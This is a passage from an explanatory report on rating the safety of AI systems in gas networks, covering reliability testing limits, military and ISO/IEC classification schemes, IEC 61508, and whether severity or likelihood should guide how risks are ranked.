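A single failure of the customer assistant (e) would do the least harm, but the assistant could need the most reliable function of all. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that once a year a customer tells the assistant about a leak that will kill one person unless a crew comes, and that nothing else would bring the crew. To meet the target of 10⁻⁵, the assistant could miss only one such message in 100,000, which is at the strictest end of SIL 4. The company would do better to rely less on the assistant, for instance by showing the gas emergency number before the chat begins. If nine in ten of these customers then called the number and got help, the assistant could miss one message in 10,000. The backup regulator and relief valve together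 have to be just as reliable to meet the same target.

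## Classifying AI when its failure rate cannot be measured

The calculation for the pressure controller used an invented failure rate of one dangerous set point in 10 years. For a mechanical valve, engineers can estimate this rate from the records of many similar valves. A new AI controller has no such records, so someone would have to run it and count its failures. If failures are rare, this would take far longer than any normal trial.

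### How long a test would have to run

If a system fails at random, at a constant rate of λ per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn), which is about 5% when λn equals 3. After n hours without a failure, engineers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 3/n. To show that it is below 10⁻⁵ an hour, the upper limit for a SIL 1 function that works continuously, they need 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without a failure. If the system fails once during the test, they need about 474,000 hours in total.

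| Rate to rule out, per hour | Hours without a failure | Time with one unit | Time with 200 independent units |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ (limit for SIL 1) | 300,000 | 34 years | 2 months |
| 10⁻⁶ (limit for SIL 2) | 3 million | 340 years | 1.7 years |
| 10⁻⁷ (limit for SIL 3) | 30 million | 3,400 years | 17 years |
| 10⁻⁸ (limit for SIL 4) | 300 million | 34,000 years | 170 years |

SGN's trial of AI pressure control ran for six months in five regions, or about 21,900 hours if each region counts as an independent unit. Even if no dangerous failure occurred in that time, the 95% upper bound on the dangerous failure rate is 3/21,900 per hour, so the trial cannot rule out about 1.2 dangerous failures per region per year. The same five regions would have to run for almost seven years without a dangerous failure to bring that bound down to the SIL 1 limit.

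This problem is older than modern AI. In 1993, Butler and Finelli showed in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that standard statistical methods require impractical amounts of testing to measure the reliability of software that lives depend on. Models that extrapolate from the faults found during development did not solve the problem. The same year, Littlewood and Strigini observed in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* that developers of the most critical software usually do not rigorously demonstrate that it meets its numerical targets. In *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, Littlewood later called the levels of reliability that anyone can justify scientifically "relatively modest".

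*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that one part of IEC 61508, the main functional safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing for SIL 4 software, while another acknowledges that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate very high reliability.

Running many copies shortens the test only if they fail independently. A gas company running one copy in each of 200 districts would collect about 300,000 operating hours in two months, but copies of one model share its faults, and two summer months include no cold snaps. If a fault appears only in extreme cold, testing 200 districts on one freezing night provides little more evidence than testing one.

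For a system that only has to act occasionally, engineers count demands instead of hours. The customer assistant in example use (e) might have to miss no more than one gas report in 100,000. Showing this would take 300,000 test messages about gas without a single miss. A computer could run such a test quickly, so the assistant is easier to measure than the pressure controller. It would be harder to write 300,000 messages that resemble what customers send, including billing complaints that mention a funny smell in the last line.

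### Why a good record is weaker evidence for AI

The 3/n limit assumes that future conditions will resemble those in the test. This is reasonable for a mechanical valve, but less so for a model that can go wrong on inputs unlike its training data. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that existing methods also have difficulty recognising such inputs. A mild winter without failures is therefore weak evidence that the model will work in a severe one.

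Retraining makes the record weaker still. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024) warns that if a model keeps learning, its behaviour moves away from what engineers tested. Strictly, each new version starts with zero hours of evidence. A company that ran its model in five regions and retrained it every six months would never have more than 21,900 hours of evidence about any version. Engineers could argue that the new version is similar enough for some of the old record to count, but someone would have to judge how much.

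The National Academies compare image recognition, where a 5% error rate counts as excellent on the standard test ImageNet, with safety standards that expect some critical subsystems to have failure rates below 10⁻⁹. They consider this gap "essentially impossible to bridge through statistical learning alone". The comparison is loose because errors do not always cause accidents. A pressure controller with tight limits, for example, can be wrong quite often without hurting anyone. The comparison applies best to systems in which nothing checks the AI's output before it takes effect.

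### Severity and control instead of a failure rate

The US military standard *MIL-STD-882E* avoids the missing number. It acknowledges that estimating how often a single software function will fail is "difficult at best", and that historical data cannot supply the answer because most software is specific to one application. Engineers instead combine the severity of the possible accident with the software's control authority, using five control categories:

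| Control category | What the software does |
|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment, and nothing else can reliably detect a fault and intervene in time |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls hazardous equipment but leaves time for independent safety devices to intervene, or displays information on which an operator must act immediately to prevent an accident |
| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Issues commands that a separate controller has to complete, or supplies information for critical decisions; in both cases, several independent safeguards cover each hazard |
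| 4. Influential | Supplies safety information to an operator, but preventing an accident does not depend on the operator acting |
| 5. No safety impact | Controls nothing hazardous, and neither supplies nor passes on safety information |

The category and the severity together give a software criticality index from 1 to 5, with 1 the strictest:

| Control category | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
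|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The index determines the minimum work:

| Index | Analysis | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requirements, architecture, design and code | In-depth safety testing |
| 2 | Requirements, architecture and design | In-depth safety testing |
| 3 | Requirements and architecture | In-depth safety testing |
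| 4 | None required | Safety testing |
| 5 | None, once safety engineers have confirmed the category | None |

This table ranks the work that software needs, not the risk it poses, although it resembles a risk matrix. A project can skip the work, but must then record the software's contribution to risk as High for index 1, Serious for index 2, Medium for index 3 or Low for index 4. The programme manager must either pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting the risk.

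No later revision seems to have replaced these tables. The September 2023 changes mainly added the protection of civilians in military operations, and Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, lists no change to the software categories. A review then found 62 gaps in the standard. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *MIL-STD-882E*, wrote that a new edition, 882F, would follow if the Department of Defense approved it. In May 2026, a Department of the Air Force (2026) safety supplement still cited the 2023 version.

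### The five uses in the military matrix

Engineers who use this matrix should rate severity as if the other safeguards had failed, because the control category already gives credit for them. All five example uses are then Catastrophic, since each could lead to at least one death. Only the control category separates them. The standard was written for weapons and other military equipment, so applying it to energy takes some judgement:

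| Use | Control category | Index | What would change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Pressure controller | 2 | 1 | Category 3 (index 2) if a separate controller has to approve each set point and several independent safeguards remain |
| (b) Leak ranking | 3 | 2 | Category 2 (index 1) if inspectors only visit leaks that the model ranks highly |
| (c) Anomaly detector | 3 | 2 | Category 2 (index 1) if staff have no other alarms |
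| (d) Demand forecaster | 4 | 3 | Category 2 (index 1) if the forecast controls equipment directly |
| (e) Customer assistant | 2 | 1 | Category 3 (index 2) if several other routes bring gas reports to the emergency team |

The customer assistant gets the same classification as the pressure controller. If it only answered questions about bills, it would be in category 5 and need no safety work. Once customers use it to report a smell of gas, it can't be in category 5 because it passes on urgent safety information. A company could easily miss this if it classified the product by its main purpose.

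Whether the pressure controller is in category 1 or 2 depends on an independent shut-off valve, but the index is 1 in both. The company therefore has to do just as much work on the software, even though the valve makes an accident much rarer. This is cautious, but it gives companies less reason to install a good valve than the layer-of-protection calculation does.

The matrix is also limited by its severity scale, which has no category above one death. A forecaster that could contribute to a national blackout gets an index of 3, which is less strict than the 1 given to an assistant whose error could destroy one house. The forecaster has less control, but its worst accident might kill a hundred times as many people, and the matrix does not account for that difference.

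### Work that may be impossible for a neural network

At index 1, engineers have to analyse the code. For ordinary software, they can check that each condition in a decision, such as "if the pressure is above the limit and the valve is open", can change the outcome by itself. A neural network's code mostly multiplies and adds numbers, and the network's behaviour depends on learned parameters, possibly millions of them. Engineers can therefore check every line of code without learning how the network will behave in particular conditions, such as on a cold night.

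*Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions* (Nagy and Sivapragasam, 2021), which reports work for the US Navy, concluded that completing all the required tasks for such a function would probably be impossible. Testing every possible input is feasible only for very small models. A controller with 20 sensors, each with 100 possible readings, has 10⁴⁰ input combinations. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take 10³¹ seconds, far longer than the age of the universe.

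Nagy and Sivapragasam therefore advise developers to give the AI less control or reduce the severity of the accident it could cause. They recommend category 3 as the goal for any software that could contribute to a catastrophic accident. For the pressure controller, this would mean that a simple conventional program or an engineer has to approve each set point, with independent safeguards behind that check. The index would change from 1 to 2. Index 2 requires an analysis of the design but not of the code. They list as an open question how to analyze the design when even the developer barely understands how the network works.

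The matrix is thus more useful for deciding how much control to give an AI than for showing that a particular AI is safe.

### The international classification

ISO/IEC's 2024 report, known as TR 5469, takes a different approach. Its text, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), combines how a company uses the AI with how well engineers can verify it. The usage levels are:

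| Usage level | Role of the AI |
|---|---|
| A1 | Works inside a safety-related system and can make decisions automatically |
| A2 | Works inside a safety-related system but cannot make decisions automatically, as in diagnostics |
| B1 and B2 | Helps engineers develop a safety-related system, which can (B1) or cannot (B2) make decisions automatically |
| C | Is not part of a safety function but can affect it indirectly |
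| D | Is not part of a safety function and cannot affect it, because engineers have separated the two |

AI technology is also divided into three classes. In Class I, engineers can develop and review the AI using existing safety standards. A simple linear formula whose parameters an engineer chose by hand can qualify. Class II AI needs additional methods, which engineers can identify. For Class III, nobody knows which methods would be sufficient. Deep learning models probably belong in Class II or III.

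The pressure controller is at level C. The report's example of that level is an AI technique that changes how often a safety system has to act, and the controller does this whenever it raises or lowers the pressure. This also rules out level D, the only level at which the model may continue learning while in use, so no level covers a pressure controller that keeps learning after installation.

The demand forecaster is also at level C, because a bad forecast makes it more likely that automatic equipment will have to disconnect customers. The anomaly detector is at level A2 if the company counts it as a protection layer. The leak ranking and the customer assistant fit the scheme less well, because it concerns electronic safety systems and the safeguard behind these two is mainly a repair crew.

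Neither part of the scheme includes severity. Two level C controllers with the same kind of model are in the same cell, even if one serves 50 homes and the other 50,000. Engineers still have to account for this difference through the safety integrity level. A company could reasonably use both the scheme and the military matrix, because the scheme covers whether anyone knows how to check a given kind of model and the military matrix does not.

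*Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Egawa and Mariani, 2022), an overview of the draft, describes three designs for AI that needs extra methods. A simpler conventional system can take over when conditions become unsafe, or a supervisor can restrict the AI to outputs known to be safe. If neither is possible, several AI models can vote. Different teams would build the models, using different training data and sensors, so that they share fewer faults. Voting is the least convincing of these designs because its benefit depends on the models failing independently. Butler and Finelli questioned that assumption even for conventional programs written by separate teams.

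TR 5469 describes methods but does not require them. Its successor, TS 22440, is meant to add requirements. Companies will use its first part together with existing functional safety standards, according to *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN. The third part, which contains examples, was still a committee draft when its comment period closed on 11 April 2026 (ISO/IEC, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems — Part 3*).

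*Safety Integrity Levels for Artificial Intelligence* (Diemert, Millet and colleagues, 2023) proposed an additional grade that depends on severity. Engineers first set an ordinary SIL, then adjust it for the complexity of the AI's task, which they judge by how varied the inputs are and how much the outputs can differ for the same input. The resulting "AI-SIL" determines which development and testing methods they should use. At the same ordinary SIL, a customer assistant that reads free text would probably need stricter methods than a pressure controller that reads a few sensors. This seems sensible, but the grade still prescribes methods rather than measuring a failure rate.

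The British, American and Canadian nuclear regulators took a position closer to the military one in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). Under their joint principles, how much care an AI system needs depends on the consequences of its failure and on its autonomy.

### What IEC 61508 advises about AI

A table in IEC 61508 gives recommendations for software techniques at each SIL. It lists "Artificial intelligence – fault correction" as not recommended for SIL 2, 3 and 4, but people disagree about how much this entry covers.

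Sovrano and Masetti (2022), in *Foreseeing the Impact of the Proposed AI Act on the Sustainability*, read it as a practical ban on AI in many critical systems. They explain that AI can make software harder to understand, predict, test and verify against its specification. They found similar restrictions in standards for trains, process plants, nuclear power and aircraft.

Braband and Schäbe read the entry more narrowly, as covering AI that corrects faults in the control system itself, for example by working around a broken component. The entry is next to a similar one on systems that reconfigure themselves while running. Such changes would make the control system unpredictable when a fault had already occurred. AI that performs the system's normal task is a planned feature, so on this reading the entry does not apply to it.

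The narrow reading fits the wording better but does not help a developer much, because the reasons Sovrano and Masetti give apply to most neural networks, whatever their task. The rest of the standard also calls for engineers to write a specification and check the software against it, but machine-learning models get much of their behaviour from data. A company that wanted to use a neural network in a SIL 3 shut-off would struggle to comply even without the entry.

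The entry hardly matters for the pressure controller and the demand forecaster because neither is a safety function. It would matter if a company replaced the shut-off valve's logic with AI, or claimed that its anomaly detector reduced accidents by more than the factor of 10 to 100 that SIL 1 covers.

Sovrano and Masetti expected the standard to change or be replaced by 2024, opening critical infrastructure to AI, but the 2010 edition and its entry on AI still apply. The planned revision of the first part clarifies the standard's scope on AI, but the entry is in the third part, on software, so that revision alone would not remove it.

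### Can an AI system have a SIL like any other black box?

Braband and Schäbe's view that engineers can treat an AI system as a black box is right for setting the reliability requirement. If a shut-off has to work 999 times in 1,000 to protect the people in the houses, that requirement is the same whether a spring or a neural network closes the valve.

The hard part is showing that the system meets the requirement. Ordinary software always gives the same output in the same state, so the standard treats its faults as design errors that careful work can reduce to an acceptable level. A learned classifier will get some fraction of cases wrong even if its code is perfect. Braband and Schäbe therefore propose reserving part of the permitted failure probability for the model.

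Their example is a classifier that sorts objects into "left" and "right" using one measurement. For a SIL 1 function, the total probability of failure per demand may be at most 0.1. They give half of this to the hardware and half to the model. The model's 0.05 then has to cover two things: the probability of a dangerous misclassification, α, and the possibility that the training sample gave a misleading picture of the objects. With a probability γ for each of two confidence limits, the condition is:

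α + 2γ = 0.05

They choose α = 0.025 and γ = 0.0125. At the upper limit for SIL 4, the total budget would be 0.0001 instead of 0.1, so the same split would leave 0.00005 for the model.

The calculation works because Braband and Schäbe assume that the measurements in each group follow a normal distribution. In a gas network, nobody knows the true distribution of every combination of weather, demand and equipment faults. Braband and Schäbe call their example academic and challenge other researchers to solve a slightly harder problem by making a safety argument for a classifier of points in two dimensions when the true model is unknown. They argue that if nobody can do this, at least some kinds of AI should not be used in safety functions.

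Long operating experience could in principle replace this analysis. Braband and Schäbe put the requirement at 3 million failure-free hours for SIL 1 and 300 million for SIL 4, and acknowledge that such totals are hard to reach. Their SIL 1 figure is ten times the 300,000 hours calculated above because it is based on the strict end of the SIL 1 range.

They see two ways to avoid the problem. A company can use AI only where its failure would have no critical consequences, or it can add a simple conventional system with the necessary SIL that checks every dangerous decision and blocks the harmful ones. The AI then needs no SIL of its own and can be a black box, as long as engineers can verify the conventional system.

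### Does rigorous work make failures rare?

The military matrix and the SIL methods for software prescribe more work for more dangerous software. Critics can fairly object that nobody has shown that a given amount of work leads to a given failure rate. For very rare failures, nobody could show this, because it would take the same decades of testing that the methods are supposed to replace. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011) make the related point that more evidence can increase confidence that a system fails less than once in 1,000 demands, but will rarely remove all doubt.

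Rigorous analysis can also miss hazards that the specification leaves out. *MIL-STD-882E* offers only more confidence that software will perform as specified. If the specification for a pressure controller omits abandoned mains, even a perfect analysis will confirm that the controller meets its specification and miss the danger from those mains.

The work is still useful despite these objections, because reviews and tests find real faults, and it makes sense to look hardest where a fault could kill someone. But an index cannot be turned into a probability. An engineer who has completed the index 1 tasks has no basis for entering "once in 1,000 years" into a layer-of-protection calculation.

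A company can instead use the weak evidence it has and let other equipment make up the difference. In the earlier example, a backup regulator and a relief valve each failed once in 100 demands. If the only evidence about the controller is a failure-free trial like SGN's, the cautious figure is 1.2 dangerous set points a year, not the 0.1 assumed there:

1.2 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00012, or 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ accidents a year

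This is 12 times the target of 10⁻⁵ for an accident that kills one person. To close the gap by testing the controller, the company would have to run it without a dangerous failure for 30 years in one district, or for six years in five districts. It could instead add an independent shut-off valve that fails no more than once in 12 demands. About 36 successful tests in a row would be enough to show that the valve is this reliable.

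## How much weight severity should carry

A gas company can only improve a few AI systems at a time, so it has to decide which come first. Suppose Use A fails once in 1,000 years and kills ten people each time, while Use B fails once in 50 years and kills one. Nobody would know a real system's failure rate this well, but even engineers who agree on these numbers can disagree about which use is worse.

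### Three ranking rules

Expected harm is the average number of deaths a year, which is the frequency of the accident multiplied by the deaths it causes. Use A has an expected harm of 0.01 and use B of 0.02, so B comes first. Ranking by worst-case severity ignores the frequency and puts A first, because ten deaths are worse than one. A third rule takes account of frequency but gives large accidents extra weight:

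score = frequency × severity^α

When α is 1, the score is the expected harm. The higher α is, the more severity matters, and a high enough α gives the same ranking as severity alone.

| Rule | Use A | Use B | Comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected harm (α = 1) | 0.01 | 0.02 | B |
| α = 1.3 | 0.02 | 0.02 | Neither |
| α = 2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | A |
| Severity alone | 10 deaths | 1 death | A |

Use B scores 0.02 at every α, because 1 to any power is 1. Use A reaches the same score when 10^α equals 20, which happens at an α of about 1.3.

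At that point, each death in a ten-death accident counts twice as much as a death on its own, and at an α of 2 it counts ten times as much. Anyone who chooses an α above 1 therefore has to explain why a death matters more when nine other people die in the same accident, since it makes no difference to the victim. TU Delft's *Safety Standards*, a chapter of an engineering textbook, gives public aversion as the reason, because people may judge an explosion that kills 1,000 differently from 1,000 separate deaths on the roads. Large accidents can also overwhelm hospitals and fire services, but a company could count the resulting extra deaths directly instead of raising α.

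The idea goes back to the early days of nuclear safety, when an engineer named Farmer proposed a form of aversion to large accidents. Momal surveyed a panel of nuclear safety professionals in *Estimating Farmer's risk aversion*, and their answers tended to support Farmer. This shows that some experts share the preference, but not that it is right.

The ranking by expected harm is also fragile. If use A really fails once in 500 years instead of once in 1,000, the two uses tie. To rule out a rate that high with 95% confidence, the company would have to run A for 1,500 years without a failure.

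### Limits on accidents with many deaths

Governments have disagreed about α too. The Dutch limit for chemical plants and similar sites, as TU Delft describes it, falls with the square of the number of deaths:

frequency of accidents that kill n or more people ≤ 10⁻³ ÷ n² a year

An accident that kills at least ten people should therefore happen no more than once in 100,000 years, and one that kills at least 100 no more than once in 10 million years. This corresponds to an α of 2. Use A would exceed the limit by a factor of 100. The limit would not apply to Use B, because Dutch policy considers group risk only for accidents that kill at least ten people.

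The Netherlands has treated floods differently. According to *How safe is safe enough?*, a thesis on Dutch safety policy, the cost-benefit analyses for flood defences give every death the same weight, which corresponds to an α of 1. Yet an advisory committee on flood defences had proposed penalising large accidents by adding three standard deviations to the expected number of deaths. The committee meant this measure for national totals, but applying it to the two uses gives A about 0.96 and B 0.44, so A comes first.

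The limit for chemical sites was a reference value rather than a hard legal limit, and municipalities had some freedom to depart from it, according to Landelijk Platform Veilige Leefomgeving's *Veranderingen externe veiligheidsbeleid* (2020), a guide for Dutch local authorities. The guide also reports that an evaluation found the curves used to present group risk did not match how officials and residents thought about danger.

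Since January 2024, Dutch policy has relied instead on "attention areas", the zones around a hazardous site where a fire, explosion or toxic cloud could kill people indoors. A municipality that plans new buildings in such a zone has to consider how to protect their occupants. NIPV's *Impact van de Omgevingswet op externe veiligheid* (2020), a fact sheet on the new law, explains that authorities no longer have to calculate the old curve but must still take account of the chance of ten or more deaths.

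Companies and local authorities wanted the zones to end where a person's risk of death falls to one in 100 million a year, but the government refused. In about a third of cases, that line lay inside the company's own site or only just beyond it, according to Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Aanpassing berekeningswijze aandachtsgebieden* (2023), a letter from the infrastructure ministry to parliament. In those cases, municipalities would not have had to consider accidents that could reach well beyond the site. The ministry wanted them to see the whole area in which people lacked protection, even if an accident was unlikely.

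Likelihood still matters in the Dutch system. Homes remain subject to a separate limit on an individual's risk of death, set at one in a million a year. Under the 2020 guide, accidents expected less than once in a billion years were also excluded when the zones were drawn.

Britain's criterion comes from HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), which treats an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more often than once in 5,000 years. HSE derived this limit from the industrial sites at Canvey Island on the Thames, where ministers judged the risk "just tolerable" after improvements. The Dutch formula sets the limit at once in 2.5 million years, which is 500 times stricter. TÜV Rheinland's *Societal risk criteria* finds that national limits differ by a factor of more than 100 and questions the merits of the Dutch one. The 500-fold figure exaggerates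 the difference between the British and Dutch limits, because the British limit is the worst risk a company may run, and companies below it must still make improvements.

HSE applies its criterion to a whole activity, such as all the plant on one site or a cross-country pipeline. A gas company could likewise apply it to an AI model across all 200 districts where the model runs. If a failure in any district could kill 50 people, and the districts fail independently, each district would have to average less than one such accident in a million years to keep the total below one in 5,000 years.

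### Reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable

British companies must also reduce risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which means adopting a safeguard unless its cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. In 2001 HSE valued the prevention of one death at about £1 million. At that price, a safeguard that prevents every accident is worth £10,000 a year in use A and £20,000 a year in use B.

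Severity affects what counts as "grossly" disproportionate. HSE's *COMAH Safety Reports*, guidance for sites with major hazards, says that judgements about disproportion should take account of large numbers of people dying at once. Suppose inspectors expect the company to spend up to three times the benefit on use B and up to ten times the benefit on use A. The company would then have to spend up to £60,000 a year on B and £100,000 on A. These multipliers are invented, but any multiplier for A more than twice B's would put A ahead of B, as any α above 1.3 does.

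How much a company has to prove depends on its level of risk. If the risk is intolerable, HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH* requires action almost regardless of cost. In the middle range, the company has to make a specific case in proportion to the risk. If the risk is broadly acceptable, it can rely on established good practice, provided that practice is up to date and relevant. An AI pressure controller would be unlikely to qualify for this lighter treatment because there is little established practice to follow.

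A low average risk is not enough to decide how strong safeguards should be. In the late 1990s, the public's risk of dying from a gas fire, explosion or carbon monoxide poisoning was about one in 1.5 million a year, below the one in a million that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. HSE still took enforcement action, partly because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and putting their tenants, often young people, at greater risk.

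### The argument for putting severity first

The argument for ranking AI uses mainly by severity has five premises:

1. Nobody knows how often the AI will fail dangerously.
2. Some of the harm is irreversible.
3. The people at risk have not agreed to it.
4. Copies of one model can fail together.
5. An attacker will look for the worst outcome.

The argument is that if all five claims are true, a company should first put safeguards on the uses that could do the most harm, without waiting for estimates of how likely that harm is.

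The most important premise is that the likelihood of harm is unknown, because nobody can calculate expected harm without a frequency. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2024) discusses a rule for such cases called maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls, who thought the rule made most sense when the probabilities are unknown, the chooser cares little about what they might gain by taking the risk, and the worst outcome is one they could hardly accept. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic.

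A neural network that replaces the spring in a shut-off valve may meet all these conditions. The spring already works, so the company gains little, and a failure could destroy homes. The pressure controller in example use (a) does not meet the second condition, because lower leakage is a substantial gain.

Engineers also usually know something about the likelihood. A failure-free trial puts an upper bound on the failure rate, even if a loose one, and engineers can test the valves behind the model. Sunstein suggests a break-even calculation when people know the range but not the probabilities within it. Suppose an extra valve costs £2,000 a year and would prevent an accident that kills ten. At £1 million a death, the valve is worth buying if the accident would otherwise happen more than once in 5,000 years. Engineers who cannot tell whether it would happen once in 100 years or once in 1,000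 can still decide to buy the valve. If their range runs from once in 100 years to once in a million, the calculation can't determine whether the valve is worth buying, and severity becomes a more reasonable guide.

**Irreversible harm.** HSE requires stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible or affect future generations. But a death in use B is as irreversible as a death in use A. Irreversibility is a reason to put lives before money, but it does little to show that ten deaths together are worse than ten apart. The argument is stronger when applied to learning, because a company can correct a model after a series of minor faults but has no chance to do so in time if the first sign of a fault is a disaster.

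People accept much greater risks when they choose them than when others impose them. TU Delft reproduces a proposed scale of acceptable risk that runs from a one-in-100 yearly chance of death for mountain climbing to one in a million for living near a factory. HSE's limit for the public is ten times stricter than its limit for workers. Residents rarely have a say in whether software controls the gas pressure in their street, so they have a good claim to the stricter limit.

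However, that claim concerns each person's own risk, which depends on frequency as well as severity. If uses A and B each affect a district of 7,000 people, with the risk spread evenly, a resident's yearly chance of death is about 1.4 in a million from A and 2.9 in a million from B, so someone who cares only about consent should deal with B first.

**Shared models.** Suppose a model runs in 200 districts, and in each district it fails once in 1,000 years, killing one person. The expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year whether the districts fail separately or all on the same night. At an α of 2, separate failures score 0.2 and simultaneous ones score 40. The possibility that a shared model fails everywhere at once therefore cannot justify an α above 1, because it affects the score only after someone has chosen such an α.

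It does show that if all 200 districts can fail together, the company has to rate the severity of that joint failure, which is 200 deaths.

A random fault in a pressure controller often produces a slightly wrong set point, but an attacker can send every district the highest set point the equipment will accept, all at once. Past failure rates are little help in predicting such an attack, so engineers should rate the controller by the worst command it could send. But attackers prefer easy targets, so a poorly protected system that could kill two people may be more likely to be attacked than a well-isolated one that could kill 20.

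The best reasons for giving severity extra weight are therefore that the likelihood of harm can be unknown and that attackers may try to cause it. The irreversibility of harm and the lack of consent from the people exposed to it mostly support stricter control of all life-threatening uses, however many people each accident would kill.

### Probability neglect

Sunstein (2002) argued in *Probability Neglect* that people who feel strong emotions about a danger focus on how bad it would be and give too little thought to how likely it is. He wrote that it could be reasonable to pay $100 to remove a one-in-1,000 chance of losing $900, but that something has gone wrong if the same person would pay as much to remove a one-in-100,000 chance. Governments that respond to such fears may spend heavily for little benefit and overlook larger risks.

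Four young people died on a canoeing trip at Lyme Bay in 1993. Three years later, the British government began licensing providers of adventure activities, even though the historical risk of death was low. A critic could call this probability neglect, but the Health and Safety Executive explained it by the high standard of care that people expect from organisations that look after the young.

Defenders of severity can reply that Sunstein himself conceded that people who cannot assign probabilities "might do well to focus on the worst case". This answers the objection for the AI model itself but not for the equipment around it. If one station's shut-off valve fails once in 1,000 demands and another's fails once in ten, a ranking that treats the two stations alike ignores information the company already has.

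### Worst cases that put everything in the top class

One can imagine a way for almost any failure to kill someone. All five example uses reached the top category of the US military scale once engineers assumed that every other safeguard had failed. HSE warns that basing decisions on unrealistic worst cases overestimates risks, alarms the public and achieves benefits at disproportionate cost.

The usual answer is to consider only credible accidents. HSE allows scenarios that range from the most likely worst case to the worst possible one, depending on how uncertain the risk is. For an AI system, that could mean assuming, as before, that only the safeguards that share a part with the model fail. Deciding which accidents are credible requires a rough judgement about likelihood, so a company that claims to rank by severity alone has usually made one already.

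The worry about alarming people may be exaggerated. Ministerie van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Infrastructuur en Waterstaat* (2025) describes Dutch research on how residents reacted to online maps of the attention areas. Residents interpreted the zones in different ways but were not greatly frightened, and they trusted the government to keep them safe. Their reaction is reassuring about the maps, but it would be less so if that trust were misplaced.

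### Frequent small harms

Suppose a company uses AI for two tasks, A and B, at 200 sites each. Over five years, A causes an average of one accident, which kills ten people, while B causes an average of 20 accidents, which kill 20 people in total. If the company can fix only one, ranking them by the severity of each accident would lead it to fix A, and ten more people would die every five years than if it had fixed B.

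Frequent accidents are easier to notice. After the first year the company would probably have a record of several deaths from B, and its managers would come under pressure to act regardless of the original ranking. A might cause no harm before the company replaced the model. This is a reason to spend more effort looking for A's faults in advance, and to rely more on records and repairs for B.

The reply fails for harm that nobody records as an accident. Leakage might be slightly higher in every district, or a customer assistant might misfile a report of gas, causing an hour's delay before the customer rings the emergency number. A company that ranks by severity has to look for these harms.

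### The cost of withholding AI

A ban on an AI system can also lead to deaths. In the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein argued that the precautionary principle, taken literally, forbids every course of action, including doing nothing. HSE similarly gives the example of a solvent ban that may lead factories to use a more dangerous solvent.

AI can protect people from accidents as well as cause them. *Artificial Intelligence and Major Accident Risk* (Ringstad, Fernandes and Ludvigsen, 2025), written by safety specialists at the Norwegian energy company Equinor, points out that AI could shut down equipment in an emergency or help operators diagnose a fault when alarms flood the control room. If a regulator delays such a system, the deaths it would have prevented are as serious as those caused by a faulty one, even though nobody can identify the people it would have saved.

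The harm from delaying the pressure controller is easier to estimate. Suppose the 16% leakage cut that SGN projected would prevent 1,000 tonnes of methane emissions a year across 200 districts, the invented amount used in the earlier leakage example. At the rate of ozone deaths that McDuffie and colleagues estimated, each year of delay would eventually cause about 0.76 deaths. If a dangerous failure of the controller would kill ten people, delay would save lives overall only if such failures happened more often than about once every 13 years across the whole network, or about once every 2,600 years in each district.

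If a company refused to install the controller until it could prove that such accidents were rarer than once in a million years, HSE's broadly acceptable limit, the delay might therefore lead to more deaths than it prevented. Including climate damage in the calculation would strengthen the case for going ahead. But the calculation counts distant ozone deaths in full, and some people will give these less weight than deaths nearby.

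Supporters of giving severity heavy weight can answer that there is usually an option between installing a system without restrictions and withholding it. The controller saves gas by lowering the pressure, but the explosion risk comes from raising it. A fixed limit at the highest setting staff previously used would therefore preserve almost all of the savings. It would stop the model from setting a dangerous pressure, but it would not stop a regulator from jamming open.

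Other uses have no such limit. A leak-ranking model helps only if crews follow its order, and any leak it moves up the list pushes another one down. The company has to compare the new ranking's mistakes with the old one's.

### Severity first, then likelihood and benefit

One compromise is to use severity to decide which companies have to produce evidence before they switch a system on, and then use likelihood and benefit to decide whether they may use it and with what restrictions. The Dutch attention areas work much like this. A municipality has to consider the danger anywhere an accident could reach, but it may still allow building there.

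This order suits AI because engineers can estimate the worst credible accident before a system has run. If they overrate the severity, the company does some unnecessary analysis but does not lose a useful system. Probability neglect is also less of a danger, because somebody has to consider likelihood before the final decision.

However, if only accidents that could kill ten or more people trigger the duty to produce evidence, the compromise never requires evidence for use B, although B has twice the expected harm of use A. This gap would close with a second trigger based on the total harm, including leakage, that a system could cause in a year across all its copies.

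It is harder to decide what to do when the evidence is inconclusive, as it usually will be for the model's failure rate. If the regulator always refuses permission in such cases, it is in effect deciding by severity, but always granting permission would make the evidence a formality. HSE warns against "paralysis by analysis", in which people use the need for more information as an excuse to put off a decision.

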